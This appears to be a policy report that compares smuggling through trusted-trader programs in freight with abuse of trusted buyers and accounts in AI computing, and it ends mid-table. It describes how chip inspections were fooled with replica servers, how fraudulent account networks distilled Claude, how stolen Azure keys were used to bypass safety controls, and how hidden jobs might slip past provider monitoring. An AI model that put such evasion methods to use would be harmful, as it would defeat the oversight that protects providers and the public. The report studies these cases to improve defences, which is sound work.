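Dogs can check certified vehicles while they wait, which preserves most of the time the lane saves. SecurityInfoWatch reported that in the 2007 case at Calexico, a dog alerted to a truck in the FAST queue that was carrying 8.85 tons of marijuana with a shipment of televisions. CBP's *'Trusted Traveler' Arrested for Alleged Narcotic Smuggling* (2009) describes a similar alert in the San Ysidro SENTRI lane that led to 76 pounds in the roof of a car.

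Scanners also work the same way regardless of a driver's status. CBP's *Contraband Interceptions Show Strong Start to Month of June* (2006) reports that officers using a truck X-ray found almost 1,636 pounds of marijuana among grapes, and apparently learned only later that the driver belonged to FAST.

### Informants and encrypted phones

A border search usually produces drugs and a driver, who may know less about the scheme than anyone else involved. Investigators made more progress when someone inside the scheme talked. An informant's recordings exposed the El Paso ring, and a money launderer helped build the case against the New York flight attendants. The search of the *MSC Gayane* followed an existing investigation into cocaine on the company's ships.

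In the port cases, police uncovered much of the abuse through access to encrypted phone networks. The weight check in Limón exposed a load, but investigators learned of de Valk's part in it only through SkyECC. The mango shipment connected Hassan O. to a single load, while the messages on his phone suggested that he was involved regularly.

Messages can therefore reveal loads that got through and people who never went near the cargo, which no search of a container could do.

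Traffickers write openly on a messaging network only while they trust it, so it becomes less useful once arrests make it obvious that police have broken into it. Police also learn little from the messages about employees whom smugglers threaten in person. Because they see only the users of networks they manage to enter, the resulting prosecutions are a poor guide to how common corruption is at different ports.

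### What validation visits find

No published smuggling case appears to have begun with a validation visit, though some cases may have. CBP officials told GAO that specialists in the field offices may identify incidents, but the officials couldn't say how many.

These visits are better at finding weak security than at detecting smuggling. In the inspector general's 2011 sample, they showed that 5 of 11 certified carriers fell short of the minimum criteria. Finding those weaknesses may prevent smuggling later, but a locked gate and complete seal records on the day of a visit don't show what a driver did the week before.

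The timing of visits also makes a direct discovery unlikely. If a carrier's trucks held drugs on ten days a year, a visit on a random day would fall on one of those days less than 3 percent of the time, and the specialist would still have to open the right trailer. CBP's 2025 work plan allowed virtual as well as in-person visits. A specialist on a video call can review procedures but is even less likely to find contraband.

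CBP would struggle to visit members much more often with its current staff. In July 2025, CTPAT had 157 employees, including headquarters staff. Revalidating almost 11,000 members every four years takes about 2,700 visits a year, or 17 per employee. The program's budget stayed at $40.5 million a year from fiscal 2020 to 2025, which is about $3,700 per member.

### Thirty-five investigations

Individual smugglers usually lost their trusted status quickly. In the tomato case and at Calexico in 2010, CBP revoked the driver's membership when it announced the arrests. It took much longer to decide what to do about certified firms.

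CBP's written guidance required a "post-incident analysis" of every security incident involving a CTPAT member. This is a standard investigation to establish which firms were at fault and whether CBP should suspend or remove them. GAO found that staff did 35 of these analyses for about 2,200 incidents in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, or fewer than 2 for every 100 incidents.

Officials said staff do the analysis only when the program's leaders tell them to after reviewing further information about the incident. The firm involved supplies that information, so its own account can help it avoid an investigation. The officials called the written guidance outdated and said they had begun discussing an update in April 2025, six months after GAO started its audit.

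Some selection makes sense, because fully investigating an airline over one parcel with a small trademark violation would probably waste time. But certified importers and highway carriers on the Mexican border, whose status most clearly reduces inspections, had up to 127 incidents. Even if all 35 analyses had concerned those two groups, CBP would have left almost three-quarters of their incidents unanalyzed.

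The workload would have been considerable but probably manageable. An average of 440 incidents a year comes to about three per employee, although the 2024 total was far higher. CBP had not estimated how much staff time the incidents would take. Officials told GAO this was partly because they didn't expect members to be involved in incidents, but the program already had a procedure for investigating them.

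### Suspensions and removals

CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 firms involved in incidents, or 35 percent. But GAO found the records behind this figure too unreliable for the analysis it had planned. Of the 166 records, 99 lacked at least one piece of information, and 59 gave neither the type nor the place of the incident. In 24 of those 59, staff had given an unspecified incident as the reason for removing the firm.

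GAO also found 30 instances of apparent duplicates and 7 missing records. If each duplicate was one extra entry, 136 actions remain, or 143 with the missing records added. Those 143 actions would represent 30 percent of the 480 firms, assuming no firm appears twice for separate incidents.

CBP rarely established whether a firm was at fault, so it is unclear whether a third is too few or too many. The total would be the same even if CBP had punished many innocent firms and left guilty ones in the program.

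Certified firms seem to lose their status more often for other reasons. AIAG's *Highway Carriers & Importers Facing CTPAT Validation Challenges*, a blog post from an auto-industry association, cites a 2021 study of the program showing that CBP suspended or removed 402 highway carriers and 348 importers in 2018 and 2019 combined. That is far more than the 166 firms of all types in the five years GAO examined.

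CT Strategies' *CTPAT Suspensions* lists missing documents, outdated security profiles and repeated failings at validation among the causes of suspension. Firms may therefore lose their certification fairly often because of validation visits, even if the visits rarely expose smuggling. The two sets of figures cover different years, though, and CBP may have become more lenient after 2019.

### The airline with 117 incidents

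GAO read the records of five randomly chosen firms involved in incidents to see how CBP made its decisions. For eight incidents, staff had written that they would not investigate, without explaining why.

One of these involved an airline. In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication in a case connected with the airline. CBP neither investigated nor suspended the airline after the seizure. The airline was involved in 37 more incidents before CBP suspended it in October 2023, and in 3 during the suspension. CBP reinstated it in April 2024. Another incident occurred that day, and by the end of September the airline had been involved in 76 since its return. CBP took no further action against it in that period.

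That makes 117 incidents in three years. The airline averaged about 1.5 incidents a month before its suspension and about 14 a month after its reinstatement. Its performance probably worsened less than that increase suggests, because around that time CBP began recording minor cases it had previously left out. The total for all certified airlines rose from 99 in fiscal 2023 to 428 in fiscal 2024. The quiet months of the suspension are hard to interpret for the same reason.

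The suspension may have done little to stop smuggling, since an airline's certification probably has little effect on inspections. CBP could have learned more by finding out who sent the seized packages. If most came from a few customers or one freight forwarder, the airline could have refused their cargo or screened it more closely. The 37 incidents should have been enough to justify a post-incident analysis, which might have found such a pattern.

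CBP's suspensions of different carriers are also hard to reconcile. It suspended MSC for 90 days after finding about 20 tons of cocaine on the *Gayane*, but suspended this airline for about six months after a string of smaller cases. GAO found that CBP had no clear, documented criteria for such decisions, though there may have been good reasons for the difference, such as how quickly each company improved its security.

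### The case for working with the firm

CBP officials told GAO that staff try to work with a firm to correct security weaknesses before suspending or removing it, and that they decide each case using all available information. The law allows, but does not oblige, CBP to act against a firm that fails to meet the program's requirements.

This approach has advantages. If smugglers have used an honest carrier's trailer, the carrier may be best able to work out where they got in. While it remains a member, CBP can ask it for a plan to fix the problem and check that it follows the plan. A removed carrier can usually keep hauling cargo across the border, and although it faces more inspections, it no longer has to meet CTPAT's security criteria.

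Leniency may also encourage firms to report problems. Members must report unexplained broken seals, altered vehicles, stowaways and contraband, according to CT Strategies. Prompt reporting counts in a firm's favor, as does evidence that a rogue employee acted alone, but neither rules out a suspension. PCB's *Are You At Risk For Losing Your Certification In C-TPAT?* (2013), a customs broker's blog post, describes serious concern in the trade about how promptly customs acted after a breach, apparently even when the firm had disclosed it.

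A firm that finds drugs in its trailer has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Suppose a suspension would cost it $200,000, and removal from the program for hiding the discovery would cost $1 million. If CBP has a 5 percent chance of finding out, keeping quiet costs the firm $50,000 on average. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of suspension after a report is below 25 percent. These figures are invented, and they leave out the risk of prosecution and possible revenge by the smugglers. But when concealment is unlikely to be discovered, even a severe penalty for it won't persuade many firms to report unless CBP is lenient with those that do.

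That is an argument for leniency toward firms that come forward. It applies less well to the airline, because CBP apparently identified the airline's incidents from its own seizure records. Working with a firm also requires finding out what went wrong, which CBP did formally in only 35 cases.

As a middle course, CBP may suspend a firm's benefits during a review, such as access to the FAST lanes, while the firm still appears as "Certified" in the online system for checking a member's status, according to CT Strategies. This denies the fast lane to any smugglers who were using the firm and avoids publicly discrediting an innocent carrier, but other companies relying on the listing get no warning.

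### CBP's response to the audit

GAO now lists all six of its recommendations as implemented, based on documents that CBP supplied between February and May 2026. The most important change is that CBP now has criteria for immediate suspensions, partial suspensions and removals, and a "Vetting Threshold" table that matches types of incident with penalties. Staff also consider the findings of their investigation and any mitigating or aggravating factors.

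CBP also wrote a procedure for reviewing its minimum security criteria every year, as the law requires. It had updated them only once since 2001, in 2020. Its work plan for fiscal 2027 sets aside staff time for incidents, suspensions and appeals. According to CT Strategies, CBP's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, had set itself a January 2027 deadline for the plan, which came about nine months early. The new enforcement procedures were due in February and reached GAO in May.

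The fix for the faulty records looks weaker. GAO had suggested building checks into the CTPAT Portal to catch mistakes as staff typed them, but it accepted CBP's plan for quarterly checks instead, which will find some errors after they have been entered. The department said it had also updated the Portal in fiscal 2025 to reduce duplicates.

GAO closed the recommendations because the new procedures exist. In its update, GAO didn't report how many incidents CBP has investigated since then or how the penalty table treats repeat incidents. If the table sets penalties only by the type of incident, an airline could have 76 small seizures in six months without any being serious enough for a suspension.

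## Documented abuse of trusted buyers and accounts in computing

Companies that sell AI chips or access to AI models also have to decide which customers to trust, and they often have fewer chances than a customs agency to recheck them. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and some American AI companies don't offer their models there. Anyone shut out by these limits has a reason to go through a customer who isn't. Most of the buyers and accounts in the known cases relied on something weaker than a government certificate like CTPAT membership, such as an address in a country where chips needed no export license, a signed promise or a working password. None appears to have held such a certificate.

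### Dummy servers in Southeast Asia

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan general manager Steven Chang and an outside broker, Willy Sun. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company identified only as Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. It claimed to be the end user, but allegedly had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including about $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

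Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that Company-1 ranked 11th among Supermicro's customers in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases. Its growth attracted the attention of Supermicro's compliance team, which put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted.

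Prosecutors describe three inspections that the group tried to defeat:

1. In late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" Supermicro auditor to do the inspection. He also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.
2. For a stricter audit in August 2025, the group allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas of the servers. Sun planned for about 100 workers, with forklifts, meals and a shuttle bus. The audit recorded 2,107 units in three warehouses, while Supermicro's compliance employee was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.
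3. In December 2025, the Commerce Department sent its own officer. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Sun then allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

Counting boxes and serial numbers could not have exposed this scheme, because the group had prepared both. An auditor who switched on a few randomly chosen units probably would have exposed it, but the auditor would have had to visit in person and be someone the sales staff had not picked.

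Company-1 fits the front-company route, since prosecutors say it bought the servers for hidden customers. Liaw and Chang's alleged role is closer to that of Gerrit G., the Rotterdam customs officer who released containers. Liaw and Chang worked for the seller, which was responsible for checking the buyer, and allegedly used their positions to weaken those checks. Traffickers had to pay Gerrit G. millions, but a sales executive may already have a reason to want the shipment released, and prosecutors said the motive in this case was to drive sales.

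One observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said the scheme was apparently "not detected by the compliance function." That seems too harsh on the compliance team if the allegations are accurate. Its holds and audits suggest it suspected something, but more senior people could overrule it.

Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. Prosecutors charged none of its founders. The company paid about $455,000 to three federal agencies and set up an export-control program. Such a program may stop a careless sale but is a weak defense against a board member who knows how it works.

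The Justice Department's announcement doesn't reveal what started the investigation. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to the Reuters story *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw denied the charges in April. Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

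### Nvidia's testimony and Megaspeed

On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips but had not found proof, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia had met resistance to some of its efforts to inspect shipments. The lack of proof is not very reassuring, since Supermicro's auditors had counted 2,107 servers that prosecutors say were fakes.

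Five days later, prosecutors announced charges against another man, Sam Shao. They allege that he conspired with Liaw, Chang and others to divert Nvidia-based servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). *US indicts Megaspeed intermediary in Chinese Nvidia chip scam*, an AFP story in The Standard, describes Shao as an intermediary for the company. The charges are unproven, and Megaspeed may not be the same firm as Company-1.

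In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators also asked Huang about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. He denied giving her sensitive company information. Even if nothing improper happened, a personal tie between a supplier's chief executive and a customer could make employees reluctant to question that customer's orders.

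### Small companies with very large orders

Other cases involve buyers with much less of a reputation. In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. More than $50 million of the scheme's funding came from China, according to the Department of Justice's December 2025 announcement of the case, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

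One of Hsu's orders went through the computer maker Lenovo. In mid-January 2025, Fortune Global sent Hsu's firm, Hao Global, $1.5 million, according to court documents cited by The Wire China. Within two days, Hsu had paid Lenovo the same amount as a down payment on 2,400 chips costing $55.6 million. They agreed to split the order into three transactions, which proves little because large orders often arrive in stages. But a seller who asked where the deposit came from might have learned that Hao Global was spending someone else's money.

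Prosecutors brought related charges against two other men, Benlin Yuan and Tom Gong. They allege that Gong's associates obtained chips through straw buyers, who misled the seller by pretending that the customers were in the United States or in countries where no license was needed. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", to mislead anyone inspecting the exports, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

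In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the alleged buyer, a real-estate company called Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. Like the Atlanta produce company that arranged a delivery of electronic transformers, it was ordering goods unrelated to its supposed business, which a seller could have noticed by looking up the customer.

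In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). He allegedly used the company, Earthmade Computer, to buy and ship the equipment without licenses in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026). If the charges are true, the company's ordinary business would have made its server orders look less odd than Janford's.

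### An order that the sellers reported

In a second case from March 2026, the sellers seem to have stopped the diversion themselves. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company on behalf of a company in Thailand. The Department of Justice says 600 of them contained restricted chips, and that English and two other men intended to send the chips to China.

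Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* reports that English signed certifications that the equipment was not for China. These certifications may help prosecutors later, but they do little to stop a buyer willing to lie. Yet the purchases appeared to have failed by February 2024. The Daily Signal reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off federal law enforcement.

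The alleged Company-1 scheme also began around October 2023, so Supermicro seems to have helped expose one diversion while its co-founder was starting another. The clearest difference is that the buyers in the Thai case had no known ally inside the seller. An unfamiliar customer ordering $170 million of servers may also have looked more suspicious than a regular one. Two cases can't show which difference mattered more, but they suggest that sellers can catch a front company when nobody senior wants the sale to go ahead.

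### A country as a credential

In several of these cases, a buyer was useful mainly because of its location. A chip that needed a license for China often needed none for Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, so a company there could order it without an official reviewing the order first. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which shipments bound for China left the United States with apparently valid paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore.

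These companies differed from trusted traders because nobody had vetted them. The US government had in effect trusted whole countries, and a smuggler could take advantage of that by registering a company or finding a willing partner in one of them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. That would make an address in Bangkok less useful to smugglers, but it would not have stopped Hao Global, a Texas company, and it gives smugglers more reason to buy through American firms.

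Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China, according to EconoTimes.

### Renting chips that cannot be bought

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. Mollman reports that lawmakers have raised concerns about this. In the best-known examples, however, it broke no US export rule, because the rules restricted sending the chips to China but did not generally restrict letting a Chinese customer use them over the internet.

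In August 2024, Reuters reported on public tender documents from Chinese universities and research institutes seeking access to restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000 through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal described a much larger arrangement, in which the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for a data center that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, would use.

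These arrangements resemble the front-company route because a more acceptable firm stands between the supplier and the user. But they don't meet the third condition for abuse, because the rules didn't bar the users from having what they got. The users also made little effort to hide, and Reuters found the tenders in public databases. It is unclear what Amazon knew about the people using accounts that intermediaries had bought. Amazon said it complied with the law.

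Smuggling is harder to recognize because Chinese customers can lawfully rent servers abroad. A data-center company in Southeast Asia may have mostly Chinese customers and still be following the rules, as long as its servers stay where they are. An inspector therefore cannot rely on the customer list and has to establish where the servers are. The replicas in Company-1's warehouses were allegedly meant to prevent inspectors from finding this out.

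### False and resold accounts

Access to an AI model is even easier to pass on than a server, because the user needs only an account. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models commercially in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

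That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so a usage limit on each account might not have stopped the copying. Anthropic said the companies used proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another could replace it.

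The accounts had passed whatever checks Anthropic applied at signup. In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which it described as the paths that people setting up fraudulent accounts had most often exploited. This suggests that its checks were weakest there. A false student or startup works like a front company but is easier to set up, because it doesn't need years of honest trade, and its owner loses very little if one account is closed.

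Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. It could see the accounts directly, but it had to infer who was behind them. It also competes with the companies it accused and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, so it had an interest in publicizing the case. Still, a service provider is well placed to notice a large number of accounts making coordinated requests, whereas customs officers rarely get to compare thousands of a smuggler's loads.

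### Stolen keys and a contractor's access

Many companies connect their software to an AI service with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the paying customer. Like a release code at a container port, the key lets anyone who presents it get what the real customer is entitled to.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court, alleging that they had used keys stolen from its customers to reach its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassed the safety controls and sold access to others. Microsoft had discovered that July that customers' keys were being used to generate content that broke its rules. In February 2025, it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that the group had collected exposed customer credentials from public sources.

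This case involves identity theft, though the lawsuit's claims are allegations. The customers were genuine, so vetting them more strictly would not have helped, as with the El Paso commuters. Microsoft found the misuse by looking at how the keys were used. A thief who made only ordinary requests might have gone undetected much longer, at least until a customer questioned the bill.

The best-known case involving a restricted model came in April 2026 and concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. One member reportedly had access through work for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly guessed where to find the model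 online. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment.

The group reportedly had no interest in causing harm, but the case shows how people outside a carefully chosen list of customers can undermine it. The contractor's worker presumably had permission to use some of Anthropic's systems, though not this model. The case is therefore closest to the insider route, although there is no sign that anyone bribed or threatened the worker. The press revealed the case, and Anthropic confirmed in its statement only that it was investigating.

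### Routes with no known case in computing

| Case | Closest route | Who had checked the buyer or account | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1 and Supermicro | Front company, with insiders at the seller | Supermicro, then the Commerce Department | Trigger not disclosed; cameras recorded the label swap | Sun pleaded guilty; the rest alleged |
| Megaspeed | Front company | Nvidia, as supplier | Federal investigation | Alleged |
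| Hao Global | Front company | Lenovo accepted one of its orders | Federal investigation | Admitted |
| Gong's straw buyers | Front company | The sellers | Federal investigation | Alleged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Front company | The seller | Federal investigation | Alleged |
| Earthmade Computer | Front company | The sellers | Federal investigation | Alleged |
| Thai order for 750 servers | Front company | The seller, using signed certifications | Nvidia and Supermicro told law enforcement | Alleged |
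| Chinese users of rented chips | None; no export rule broken | The cloud provider or its reseller | Public tenders and press reports | Lawful |
| Copying of Claude | Front accounts | Anthropic, at sign-up | Anthropic's analysis of traffic | Alleged by Anthropic |
| Stolen Azure keys | Identity theft | Microsoft had accepted the real customers | Microsoft saw prohibited content | Alleged in a civil suit |
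| Claude Mythos Preview | Insider at a contractor | The contractor and Anthropic | Press report | Reported; Anthropic investigated |

Front companies dominate this list, whereas in freight there was no proven case of one gaining certified status and using it to smuggle. The most likely reason is that freight certification requires a trading history and passing a government review, while chip buyers often needed only a company name, money and a plausible destination. The list is also biased toward front companies because most of it comes from export prosecutions, which usually begin with a purchase, and because companies have little reason to disclose that their keys were stolen.

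None of these cases involves a corrupt government official. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the group deceived the Commerce Department's officer. Where a chip needed no license, there was often no official a smuggler needed to bribe. That could change as more exports require licenses, since an official will then be able to approve or refuse an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

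There is also no known case of smugglers threatening an employee of a chip seller or AI company, as they threatened the electrician on the *Gayane*. No known case closely matches the El Paso ring, which hid its own goods among an honest person's. The nearest equivalent would be someone secretly running a prohibited job on computers that a verified customer had rented. Microsoft's customers were as unaware as the commuters, but the thieves used the customers' keys separately instead of hiding inside work the customers were already doing. A hidden job would be harder to find, because the provider would see a trusted customer using its own account and might attribute any extra activity to growth.

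## What the record suggests for pre-verified compute customers

Smugglers have had little chance to exploit certified compute buyers, because few buyers hold a status comparable to CTPAT membership. But governments and AI companies have been designing such statuses so that they don't have to review every order from customers they consider safe. Pre-verified compute customers are buyers of chips, cloud computing or restricted AI access who are vetted once and then face fewer checks on each order or use.

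### Schemes that reduce checks

The closest equivalent to CTPAT is an October 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports. It allowed BIS to approve a foreign data center as a "validated end user", so that exporters could ship to it under one general authorization instead of many individual licenses (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). The rule covers most controlled items that a data center needs, including advanced AI chips (Federal Register, 2024). BIS expected about ten applications.

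It is unclear whether the 2024 data-center authorization still exists. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that also updated the authorization, according to the law firm Pillsbury. *New BIS License Types C76* describes one version, which gave data centers a single authorization if they owned their computing capacity. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that guidelines for approving data centers were still in the regulations in August 2026. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, writes that the repeal also removed the data-center framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) says only that BIS removed most of the Diffusion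 Rule. The 2024 authorization is older than that rule, so it may have survived.

The November rule also created a simpler privilege by exempting buyers with a US headquarters or parent from its new license requirement for Singapore and four other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires certain reports for the exemption, but not a government review like CTPAT's.

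In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Under the proposal, the department could exempt a provider, a foreign reseller or a type of account, based partly on whether the provider ran an effective program to deter abuse (Arnold & Porter, 2024). AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and no final version seems to have followed.

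This exemption reverses the exchange in CTPAT, where a certified importer accepts vetting in return for fewer checks later. An exempt cloud provider could skip identity checks if it agrees to monitor for abuse. Monitoring is more useful than initial vetting against a bribe or theft that happens after approval, but a provider that doesn't know who its customers are will struggle to recognize a banned one that returns under another name.

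AI companies have trusted-access programs for people such as security researchers and biologists, whose legitimate requests a model might otherwise refuse. Once vetted, these users may get a more capable model or fewer refusals. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was a stricter version of such a program.

### An argument from freight

The freight cases suggest an argument that would apply to all these schemes:

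1. Fewer checks make a status valuable to people who would fail those checks.
2. Vetting at entry cannot reveal a bribe, a takeover or a theft that happens later.
3. Some checks should therefore apply to every customer, whatever their status.

Pre-verified status is probably worth more for chips than for freight. Most unvetted containers pass without inspection, so CTPAT membership only improves a smuggler's odds. But if BIS refuses a buyer's license application, the buyer can't lawfully get the chips.

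So far, chip smugglers have had little reason to pay for such a status, because they could buy through countries where chips needed no license. Restricted companies could also lawfully rent chips abroad. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its export rules did not cover cloud computing.

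The November rule narrows both routes. Besides the new licenses for five countries, it requires a license to supply chips to any data center that the exporter knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. As these routes narrow, a verified customer's account becomes more attractive.

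Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came through its special paths for groups such as students and startups, which is some direct evidence that lighter checks attract abuse. But those accounts may also have attracted fraudsters because they were cheaper, and Anthropic did not publish a rate of abuse for each path.

The claim about later corruption is true, but such corruption explains few of the known computing cases. Most involved buyers that nobody had properly vetted, such as Janford Realtor. An exception is the alleged theft of keys from Microsoft's customers. Until sellers check their buyers reliably, stricter vetting at entry will help more in computing than in freight.

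To keep vetting up to date, the 2024 rule treated a data center's application as a continuing statement of fact and required the data center to report any material change promptly. An honest firm would probably comply, but the requirement also depended on self-reporting by anyone who had secretly taken over a data center or bribed its compliance manager.

Checking everyone makes sense only if the checks can find misuse at an acceptable cost, and computing has an advantage here. BIS could visit ten approved data centers quarterly with 40 visits a year, while CBP needs thousands for CTPAT. A cloud provider that already monitors accounts automatically can include verified customers at little extra cost. Verified firms could still benefit by skipping the license application for each shipment, but they would have to show an inspector that the chips are in the right place and working.

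### Watching use and cutting it off

A cloud provider may reply that it doesn't need to rely on status because it can monitor a customer continuously and cut off access at once. Freight does differ in this respect, since customs officers may have only one chance to inspect a container, while a provider has a new chance every day. If the provider has only a 2 percent chance per day of detecting a hidden job, it has a 45 percent chance of detecting one that runs for 30 days.

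That calculation assumes that each day's chance is independent of the others, but a monitoring system that misclassifies a hidden job as ordinary growth may do so every day.

Someone also has to act on the alert. CBP could have suspended the airline with 117 incidents much earlier than it did, and a cloud provider has an additional reason to hesitate because cutting off a large customer reduces its income. Even a quick cutoff can't take back a model the customer has already trained or answers it has copied.

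The reply doesn't apply to customers who own their chips, since there may be no outside provider to watch them. Under the 2024 rule, data centers had to send BIS a report every six months listing their chips, their customers and how each customer used the computing power. The reports were due 15 days after each period ended. If a diversion began on a random day, BIS would wait about three and a half months on average for the report covering that day, and the data center itself would write the report.

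### Confidential work

Many customers have good reasons to keep their work private. A drug company may not want a cloud provider to know which molecules it is studying, and a security firm may be examining flaws that its clients haven't fixed. The 2024 rule made some allowance for this. Data centers applying under it were asked to list their current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or other exceptional circumstances prevented it.

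A provider can do many useful checks without reading the customer's data. It can see how many chips are busy, who logs in and who pays the bill. The weight check in Limón worked in a similar way.

But measuring quantity has limits here too, because a permitted training run and a prohibited one can use the same number of chips for the same number of days. In trusted-access programs for biology or cybersecurity, the danger lies in what the user asks and what the model answers, so a company that agreed never to look at either would have little left to check. With automated review, the company's employees could see less, because a person would read only the requests that the system flags. A customer that can't accept this could still use an ordinary version of the model, with its usual refusals.

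### A single large theft

Customs agencies can tolerate some failures because each load is a small part of the trade. But one large theft of computing power might do more damage than many small ones, and one answer about a serious software flaw might be enough for an attack.

Two defenses that work against smugglers are weaker against a thief who needs only one success. Revocation limits the value of trusted status to a smuggler who wants to send hundreds of loads, but not to a thief who needs to use it only once. Random checks at customs rates don't help much either. If inspectors check 1 percent of verified orders, a thief who places one order has a 99 percent chance of avoiding them.

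Large thefts of computing power are easier to notice, however. Training an advanced model can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, and thousands of servers are hard to move without leaving records. Suppliers could also limit how much a customer receives between checks. If a verified data center orders 10,000 chips, the supplier could send five batches of about 2,000 and have an inspector test each before sending the next. The supplier would then lose at most one batch to a diversion that the inspector catches. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 made its purchases over two years, so there was time for such tests.

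This approach is less useful for restricted AI models, because all the damage may happen in one session. A company would have to check the most dangerous requests before the model answers them, even when the user is verified.

### A research firm with 4,000 chips

Suppose a drug-research firm passes vetting and rents 4,000 H100 chips in a European data center. It normally uses 2,400 of them. A year later, one of three things happens.

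| Event | Signal | Who could see it | Why they might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New owners buy the firm | A change in the company register, new administrators or a new source of payment | The provider, the bank and anyone who checks the register | The firm's name and logins stay the same |
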